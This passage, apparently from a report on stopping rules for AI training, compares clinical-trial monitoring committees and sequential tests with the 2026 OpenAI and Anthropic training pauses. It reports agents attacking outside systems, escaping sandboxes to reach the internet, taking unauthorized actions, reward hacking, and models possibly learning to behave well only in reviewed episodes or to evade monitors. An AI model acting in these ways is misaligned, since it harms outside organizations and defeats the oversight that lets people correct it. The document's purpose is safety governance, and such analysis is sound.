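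The system chooses the action with the highest expected value. Continuing costs a fixed amount each week, which covers staff, equipment and the delay to other experiments. It also exposes customers to a feature that may help or annoy them. Launching has a one-off cost and affects all customers for about a year. The calculation also includes the value of information, since another week is worth paying for if the results might change the decision. Calculating this for every possible set of future results is difficult, so the system uses reinforcement learning to find a good rule.

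The comparison used 50,000 simulated experiments of up to four weeks each, based on two years of Amazon's records. The reward is in a confidential unit.

| Method | False positives | Power | Average weeks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha spending, O'Brien-Fleming type | 0.0% | 42% | 3.64 | 1.83 |
| Wait four weeks, launch if the expected gain is positive | 5.2% | 95% | 4.00 | 3.72 |
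| Stop when the evidence ratio (Bayes factor) reaches 3 | 0.39% | 52% | 1.70 | 3.91 |
| Learned rule | 7.01% | 95% | 2.31 | 4.64 |

The learned rule earned two and a half times as much as alpha spending and made more false positives. But the method in the second row achieved about two-thirds of that improvement without ever stopping early, by launching features on weaker evidence. The simulation also generated its results from the same kind of statistical model that the learned rule was trained on, so the rule's advantage could shrink if real experiments behave differently.

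For halting a harmful system, the equivalent calculation compares the value of stopping, which can be set at zero, with the value of running for one more episode:

$$V_t = \max\bigl\{0,\; E[b - hp \mid \text{data}] + E[V_{t+1} \mid \text{data}]\bigr\}.$$

Here $b$ is the benefit of an episode, $h$ is the loss from a harm, and $p$ is the probability of harm. The last term is the value of being able to decide again later with more information.

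In an invented example, each episode of the hospital agent saves $150, each harm costs $10,000, and the harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The agent gains $50 per episode at the lower rate and loses $150 at the higher one, so on average it loses $50. A developer who considered only the next episode would halt it. But another 1,000 episodes would almost settle which rate is correct. They would lose $50,000 on average, with a 50% chance of showing that the agent is worth running. If 9,000 more episodes remained after that, and the developer ran them only if the lower rate proved correct, their expected gain would be about $225,000. This exceeds the expected $50,000 loss, so continuing is better than halting.

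Those 1,000 episodes would cause harm about 20 times on average, and the knowledge gained would mainly benefit later users and the hospital. A monitoring committee might well refuse to allow them, but it could express that objection in the formula only by raising the price assigned to harm. The result is also very sensitive to that price. At $4,000 per harm, the agent would be worth running even at a harm rate of 3%.

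A developer who wants to use this approach needs more information than alpha spending requires:

- a prior probability distribution for the harm rate, which Amazon could estimate from its many past experiments
- a common unit for injuries, benefits and delay
- a time horizon and a forecast of how many people the system will affect
- a model of how the harm rate will change if the system continues.

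A company with thousands of similar experiments can check its priors and forecasts against experience, at least on average. For a new kind of AI agent, those priors and forecasts would be largely guesswork, especially if the agent's worst harms have never happened. The approach is most convincing for frequent, minor harms that people can reasonably quantify. Wan and colleagues also allow for guardrails, which end an experiment automatically when a safety metric crosses a limit. A developer could weigh slow responses and extra logins this way while keeping a fixed rule for injuries.

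### Models that keep learning after release

The risk-monitoring experiments described above mostly changed the data and kept the model fixed. If a model keeps learning, its risk can change even when its users behave exactly as before. In principle, the lower bound on average risk can cover both cases, because it uses the loss from each episode, whatever caused it, and can track an average of risks that each depend on earlier episodes.

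Learning can break the assumptions in new ways. If the team trains the model on reviewed episodes and then scores it on them, the measured risk will be too low, so the team has to record each episode's loss before the model learns from it. When labels are machine-made, the correction also requires the model to behave the same way in reviewed and unreviewed episodes. A model that learned to recognize which episodes people review could pass every check while its behaviour in the others got worse.

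A threshold calibrated on an earlier model version's answers is not guaranteed to work for the next version. Recalibrating after each update would fix this, but it requires new labelled examples, and the updated model would be in use while people labelled them.

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on how to monitor a model without true labels while it adapts to new data after release. That work is closer to monitoring a model that is still learning, but its guarantee depends on a hard-to-check assumption about how often a substitute for the true loss is wrong. In the photograph experiment, where the monitored model was fixed, a monitor of this type never raised an alarm in the period studied. Khosravi and Huo's experiments included models that continued to learn, but their method never halts a model.

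*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a broader system for AI that keeps changing after release. The system continually estimates how much of the risk comes from the data, the hardware and the model, then adjusts the use of each to keep the total within a budget. The paper supports this proposal with an illustrative example and theorems that hold under stated assumptions. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible.

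A simpler way to find the cause is to use a frozen copy of the released model as a control arm, like the baseline program suggested earlier. If harm rises in both versions, the users or attacks have probably changed. If it rises only in the version that is still learning, restoring the frozen copy should help.

The team also has to decide when to restart the test as the model is updated. If it starts a new test with an alpha of 5% after each monthly update, a safe system has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the tests are independent. A single test across all updates keeps alpha at 5%, but if it uses the average since release, a bad update in the eleventh month will barely change that average. A CUSUM chart with a fixed limit seems the best compromise, because it can respond to the latest update without letting the tolerated level rise over time.

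None of these experiments followed a learning system through repeated updates, halted it when an alarm sounded and measured how much harm that prevented. The studies give reasonable grounds to expect that such a monitor would keep false alarms within limits if the labels are reliable. It is much less certain how quickly the monitor would catch a harmful update in practice, because the delays reported so far come from changes that the experimenters designed.

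## What happens after a boundary is crossed

An alarm means only that the evidence has reached a preset limit. People still have to decide what to switch off, what to leave running and when to restart. Large clinical trials give an outside committee a formal part in these decisions, while AI companies have so far made them mostly on their own.

### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who review a trial's results as they accumulate and advise the sponsor, the organization responsible for the trial, whether to continue, change or end it. *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025), from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a US public-private partnership, gives recommendations for running these committees. Every committee needs clinicians who know the disease and statisticians who know trial monitoring, and some also benefit from ethicists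 and patient advocates. Members should be independent of the sponsor. They declare possible conflicts of interest at each meeting, and a member whose independence is in doubt may have to resign.

The committee sees unblinded data, meaning results broken down by treatment group, in reports prepared by a separate team of statisticians. Members can request extra analyses or hold an unscheduled meeting without notifying the sponsor, presumably because a sudden request could reveal that something was wrong. The FDA's 2006 guidance, which a 2024 draft would replace, also generally keeps interim comparisons from the sponsor, because staff who knew which treatment was ahead might recruit or assess patients differently.

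An AI developer could not copy this secrecy completely, because engineers need the logs to find faults. But the developer could have people who don't work on the training run carry out the formal test, so that engineers could not choose a convenient time for it.

The sponsor and the committee agree on a charter before the first patient enrols, covering how often the committee meets, which statistical methods it uses, whether the boundaries are binding, and how to settle disagreements. CTTI describes the statistical plan as a guide for the committee's recommendations, so reaching a boundary normally starts a discussion and does not end the trial by itself. ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on good clinical practice, also makes these committees advisory.

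CTTI also says that committees should not redesign a trial after seeing unblinded data. They should send their recommendation to leaders with the authority to act on it, not to the staff running the trial, and include as little information about the results as possible.

### The Women's Health Initiative

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormone therapy prevents heart disease after menopause. In one part of the study, 16,608 women received either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. An independent board reviewed the results every six months. According to the investigators' 2002 report, it used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, with a one-sided alpha of 2.5% for benefit and 5% for harm. The boundary for breast cancer, the main harm the designers feared, used the full 5%. The designers made the harm boundaries for seven other outcomes stricter to account for the number of outcomes tested.

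The board also followed a combined index of each woman's first serious event. The events were heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lungs, cancer of the breast, bowel or womb, a hip fracture, and death from any other cause. The index helped the board weigh the diseases the treatment might prevent against those it might cause. But it counted a hip fracture and a death equally, so it had the same weakness as a single cost that combines minor and grave harms.

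By late 1999, after five interim analyses, the board had noticed small but consistent cardiovascular harms. No boundary had been reached, and the board let the trial continue, but in 2000 and again in 2001 it had the investigators tell participants about the increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots.

At the tenth look, on 31 May 2002, the test statistic for breast cancer was 3.19, above the boundary of 2.32. The cardiovascular harms persisted but had not crossed their boundaries. The combined index pointed towards harm, with a statistic of 1.62. The board judged that the evidence on breast cancer, together with some increase in heart disease, strokes and clots, outweighed the reduction in fractures and a possible reduction in bowel cancer. It recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

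For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about 8 more breast cancers, 7 more cases of heart disease, 8 more strokes and 8 more lung clots than on placebo, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. On the combined index, the excess was 19 women.

Breast cancer develops slowly, so the designers had decided years earlier that their test would give later cases more weight. The result depended on that choice. Without the weights, the rate was 26% higher in the hormone group, with a 95% confidence interval from no increase to 59%. That corresponds to a $Z$ of about 1.96, which would not have reached the boundary. If the investigators had introduced the weights after seeing the data, critics could reasonably have dismissed the result.

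A parallel part of the study tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy. The study's sponsor, the US National Institutes of Health, ended that part in 2004, although no boundary had been reached and the board's members disagreed about what to do. The hormone had increased strokes and shown no benefit for the heart, and the sponsor considered the stroke risk unacceptable for healthy volunteers.

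### Actions short of a shutdown

When a drug trial stops for harm, patients stop taking the drug and return to ordinary care. An RL developer has more options, and the table applies four of them to the invented hospital agent.

| Action | What happens to the hospital agent | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause learning | It keeps working with its current policy | The danger lies in what it might learn next | The current policy is already harmful |
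| Return to an earlier policy | A saved copy replaces it | The fault appeared after the team saved that copy | The same environment teaches the fault again |
| Restrict the environment | It can recommend blocking an address but cannot do so itself | The harm comes from a few known commands | The harm has other routes |
| Shut down | A simpler program defends the network | The next harm could be grave, or nobody understands the fault | The replacement is worse, or there is none |

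Pausing learning is the weakest response to harm that is already happening. If the agent handles 200 attacks a day and does harm in 3% of them, it will still harm people about six times a day after learning is paused.

To return to an earlier policy, the team must estimate when the trouble began. A CUSUM chart's last reset before the alarm can serve as the estimate, because the evidence that led to the alarm began to build after it. Suppose the team saves a copy of the policy every 500 episodes, the alarm comes at episode 10,445 and the last reset was at episode 10,050. The copy from episode 10,000 probably predates the trouble, but the reset is only an estimate. The copy from episode 9,500 is safer, but using it loses another 500 episodes of learning.

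An earlier copy of the model may learn the same fault again, so Anthropic also changed the training environments when it discarded three days of training in February 2026. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Anthropic explains that it had been producing environments faster than its systems could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each had to be repaired and given a new certificate before it could be used in another run.

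Interrupting a single episode is gentler still, but an RL agent can learn from the interruption. If an episode ends without a reward whenever a monitor flags misbehaviour, training encourages the agent both to behave well and to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Leaving the interrupted episodes out of training doesn't fully solve this, because successful misbehaviour that the monitor misses still earns a reward. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the version used in RL to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier.

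### Fallbacks in the Oralytics trial

Oralytics, a dental-health trial, shows how users can still get some support when a learning system fails. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) describe how they prepared the trial's RL algorithm to run without supervision and built a system to monitor it in real time. The main trial enrolled 70 people at risk of dental disease, each for 70 days. Twice a day, before each participant's usual brushing times, the algorithm decided whether to send a phone prompt encouraging them to brush. A sensor in the toothbrush measured how well they brushed. Every Sunday the algorithm updated its policy using data from all participants.

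The potential harms were mild. Too many prompts might annoy participants into ignoring them or leaving the trial, and too few would deprive participants of the treatment. A software fault could also corrupt the data and make the trial useless. Trella and colleagues therefore required the algorithm to protect participants and to keep the data fit for later analysis.

Their fallback methods each replace one step that might fail:

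- The algorithm never sends only the next decision. It sends a schedule for the full 70 days, so the app has instructions if the connection breaks. The first day's decisions use the participant's current data, and those for the rest of the first two weeks use a reduced set of data. After that, each prompt has a 50% chance.
- If any step in choosing the actions fails, every prompt in the schedule has a 50% chance.
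- If new data are missing or malformed, the algorithm stores them but does not learn from them.

A person on the fallback schedule gets an average of one prompt a day, which is a reasonable treatment even though it isn't personalized. Choosing at random whether to send a prompt also keeps the data useful for comparing prompts with no prompts. This fallback works because both actions are safe. The hospital agent could not safely choose at random between blocking an address and leaving it alone, so its fallback would have to be a tested program.

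Staff also checked each day whether anyone had received too many or too few prompts, and called the engineers if a count was outside the set limits. Even a simple limit can produce false alarms. In an invented example, the upper limit triggers a call at 12 prompts in a week. Someone with a 50% chance of receiving each possible prompt would reach that limit in about 0.65% of weeks, so staff would make four or five needless calls over 700 participant-weeks. False alarms are harmless when they lead to a phone call, but they would matter if each one ended the trial.

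### The pauses of 2026

The table compares the three main pauses in RL training that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026.

| | OpenAI, first pause | OpenAI, second pause | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July | A research model used the internet without permission on 20 September | Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests |
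| Detection and halt | OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut it down | An alert within 15 minutes, but a manual stop only about two and a half hours later | Found in a July investigation that OpenAI's disclosure prompted |
| Scope | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, and some security tests |
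| Length | Two weeks | Training resumed on 1 October | Several weeks |
| Conditions for resuming | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | A confirmed fix and further attempts to break the system | A classifier that detects escapes, and manual review of some environments |

The first pause was part of a wider halt, in which OpenAI stopped its advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. When it described the pause in August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. Doing smaller runs first resembles the way drug developers treat a few patients before many, and it limits the harm if the new safeguards are inadequate.

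The measures were inadequate in at least one respect, since the September incident occurred about a month after OpenAI announced them. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent sent queries to a public chatbot during an information-search task. OpenAI said it would not resume training until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing. According to TechSpot, the company would never resume training the model involved and would begin a new run instead.

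OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Reuters reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted training.

The failed shutdown in September matters more than any choice of boundary. Suppose the hospital agent runs 1,000 episodes an hour with a harm rate of 3%. The e-process described earlier would cross its stopping boundary after about eight harmful episodes. If the shutdown then failed for two and a half hours, there would be another 75 harmful episodes. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, discusses the delay in the context of a push by US lawmakers for AI "kill switches". A legal requirement to have a switch would have helped here only if it also required proof that the switch worked.

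Developers can use drills to show that a shutdown works reliably. By the rule of three, if 30 shutdown drills all succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of failure is about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure. Software drills are easy to repeat, so a developer could run hundreds before a major training run, preferably under the heavy load and unusual conditions of a real emergency.

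Anthropic's incidents took longer to discover. Three happened in an outside organization's test environment, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing on 4 August. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Axios it had paused some training environments to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolation. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused because they needed human review or a newer classifier.

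### What a numerical rule would have added

The Hugging Face attack and the September escape each justified a halt by itself, so counting incidents would have added nothing on either day. The escape did little practical damage, but it showed that a critical barrier had failed.

OpenAI's later review found many more unauthorized actions in the months before July, and by October the company had informed more than 100 organizations about such incidents. One was a breach of an Australian government website in June, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The authorities did not hear about the breach until September. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation, so people can count cases of it.

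A hypothetical rule might tolerate one unauthorized action a month across all of a company's research agents and test that rate against an alternative of three. Each action would triple the evidence for the higher rate, and each month would divide it by about 7.4. If the true rate were ten a month, the evidence would usually reach 20 by the fourth action, after about 12 days. A rule like this could have led to a halt before a major incident, but only if someone had recorded the minor ones as they happened. OpenAI says that its monitoring before July did not cover every run in which models used tools. Extending that monitoring would therefore have helped more than refining the boundary.

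A numerical rule is better suited to Anthropic's trouble in the spring. Flawed environments accumulated gradually, some flaws were probably unavoidable, and the company already had reviewers who could identify them. If it had tolerated flaws in 5% of environments, a single check of about 180 randomly chosen environments would have had 80% power to detect a true rate of 10%. Monthly checks analyzed with an e-process could have shown when the review system began to fall behind, although the results would have depended on the reviewers' accuracy, which was imperfect.

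A number fixed beforehand also makes a decision easier to predict and check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad-hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A published boundary would let outsiders see whether a company had followed its own rule, but it could also tempt the company to treat everything below the boundary as acceptable. The Women's Health Initiative avoided that problem with a board that could warn participants or recommend stopping even when no boundary had been reached.

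### Restarting

A team that wants to restart a halted system usually begins by asking how harmful it was. The data that led to the alarm exaggerate the rate, as they do with scheduled looks. For the hospital agent's e-process, with a limit of 1% and an alternative of 3%, the exaggeration has a minimum size. The evidence can reach 20 after $n$ episodes, $X_n$ of them harmful, only if

$$\frac{X_n}{n} \ge 0.0182 + \frac{2.68}{n}.$$

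When an alarm occurs by episode 72, the observed harm rate is at least 5.5%, even if the agent's true rate is 1% and the alarm is false. For any later alarm, the observed rate is above 1.8%.

This makes useless repairs look effective. If the team restarts the agent after a false alarm without changing anything, its observed rate will probably fall towards 1%. If the engineers changed something before the restart, they will be inclined to credit that change for the fall. A company that halts many runs could accumulate many repairs that seemed to work.

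The team can solve this problem with fresh data by running frozen copies of the halted agent and the repaired one in a simulator, for a number of episodes fixed beforehand, and ignoring all data from before the alarm. Distinguishing a 3% harm rate from a 1% rate with 80% power takes about 600 episodes per agent. If a simulator cannot reproduce the harm, the team can use a confidence sequence, which gives a wide range that is still valid at the moment of stopping.

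Giving every restart a new test with an alpha of 5% also removes the overall false-alarm guarantee, as it does with monthly updates. More seriously, an unrepaired agent with a harm rate of 3% causes about eight harms before each new alarm, so five restarts would lead to about 40.

Dividing one alpha among successive runs would preserve the overall guarantee. With the shares that Wu and colleagues used for a series of changes to an AI system, the threshold would be 40 for the first run, 120 for the second and 240 for the third. But an agent with a 3% harm rate would then run for about 280, 360 and 420 episodes before an alarm. The test would become less sensitive after each dangerous run, when it should become more sensitive.

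A better approach is to reverse the null hypothesis after a halt. The team assumes that the repaired agent does harm in at least 1% of episodes, and restarts it only after rejecting that assumption. With an alternative hypothesis of 0.5%, each harmful episode halves the evidence against the null, and each harmless one raises it by about half a percent. A repaired agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass after about 1,900 supervised or simulated episodes on average, and a flawless one after about 600. In this test, alpha limits the chance of releasing an agent that is still unsafe, so it now makes sense to divide alpha among successive attempts. Otherwise, a team could keep submitting bad repairs until one passed by luck. If five unsafe versions were each tested at 5%, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 23%.

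Anthropic's requirement that every repaired environment be certified again puts the burden of proof in the same place. OpenAI did something similar with a model built for long tasks, as described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused internal access after the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. It built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Tests built from past failures are a sensible minimum, but a system can pass them all and still fail in a new way, so a gradual return is safer than an immediate full one.

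A system's earlier record becomes weaker evidence about the repaired system the more the repair changes it. A frozen copy restored from before the fault can keep its own record, provided it ran long enough to have one. A newly trained model, like the one OpenAI planned after September, needs a new test from the beginning. The harm budget should carry over in every case, because a repair does not undo the harm already done. If the team allowed 150 harms for the project and the halted run caused 50, the repaired agent has 100 left.

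### Who should decide

Formally, a trial's committee has no more power than an AI company's internal safety group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. In a trial, the sponsor also makes the final decision if it and the committee cannot agree.

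CTTI recommends that a sponsor who rejects the committee's advice send regulators and ethics boards its reasons and the committee's written recommendation, so that the regulators and boards can act on their own judgement. By contrast, when an AI company's leaders reject internal advice, outsiders learn of it only if the company or its staff choose to reveal it.

Companies have strong reasons to resume early. Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and that a slow developer risks losing customers to a rival. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described pacing as companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. The article adds that market pressure will affect how long such efforts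 last.

Promises made in advance have also proved easy to change. Anthropic once pledged to stop training models that crossed specified danger thresholds. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company replaced this pledge with commitments to apply safeguards and publish its evaluations. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. This is a serious argument against pausing alone for a long time, but a weak one against halting for a few weeks to repair a known fault, which Anthropic itself later did.

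Outside reviewers have had some influence. OpenAI brought in the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research, and Anthropic said it would work with METR. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the two groups found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this by late October, three weeks after training resumed. A trial committee with a charter would have been in a stronger position because it would have had access to the data from the start and a written procedure for objecting.

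The arguments for company control, mainly speed and knowledge, apply much more to halting a run than to restarting it. A committee that meets twice a year cannot respond to an agent that does damage within minutes, outsiders may not understand the system well enough to repair it, and giving more people access can create security risks. A company's own staff and software can stop a run at once, and a needless stop usually wastes only time and computing power. Restarting is rarely so urgent, and the people who most want it have money or careers at stake.

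A company could sensibly let any authorized employee or automatic rule halt a run, but require independent reviewers to agree before it restarts after a serious harm. The reviewers would judge whether the evidence met conditions written before the run and leave the choice of repair to the engineers, much as trial committees leave the design of the trial to others. After a minor halt, such as one triggered by a rise in extra logins, the company could restart the run itself and report the decision afterwards.

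Even then, an outside party must be able to enforce the agreement. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic said it wanted the mechanism to be lawful, verifiable and effective. Drug regulators can suspend a trial even if its sponsor objects, which is partly why the committee's advice carries weight.
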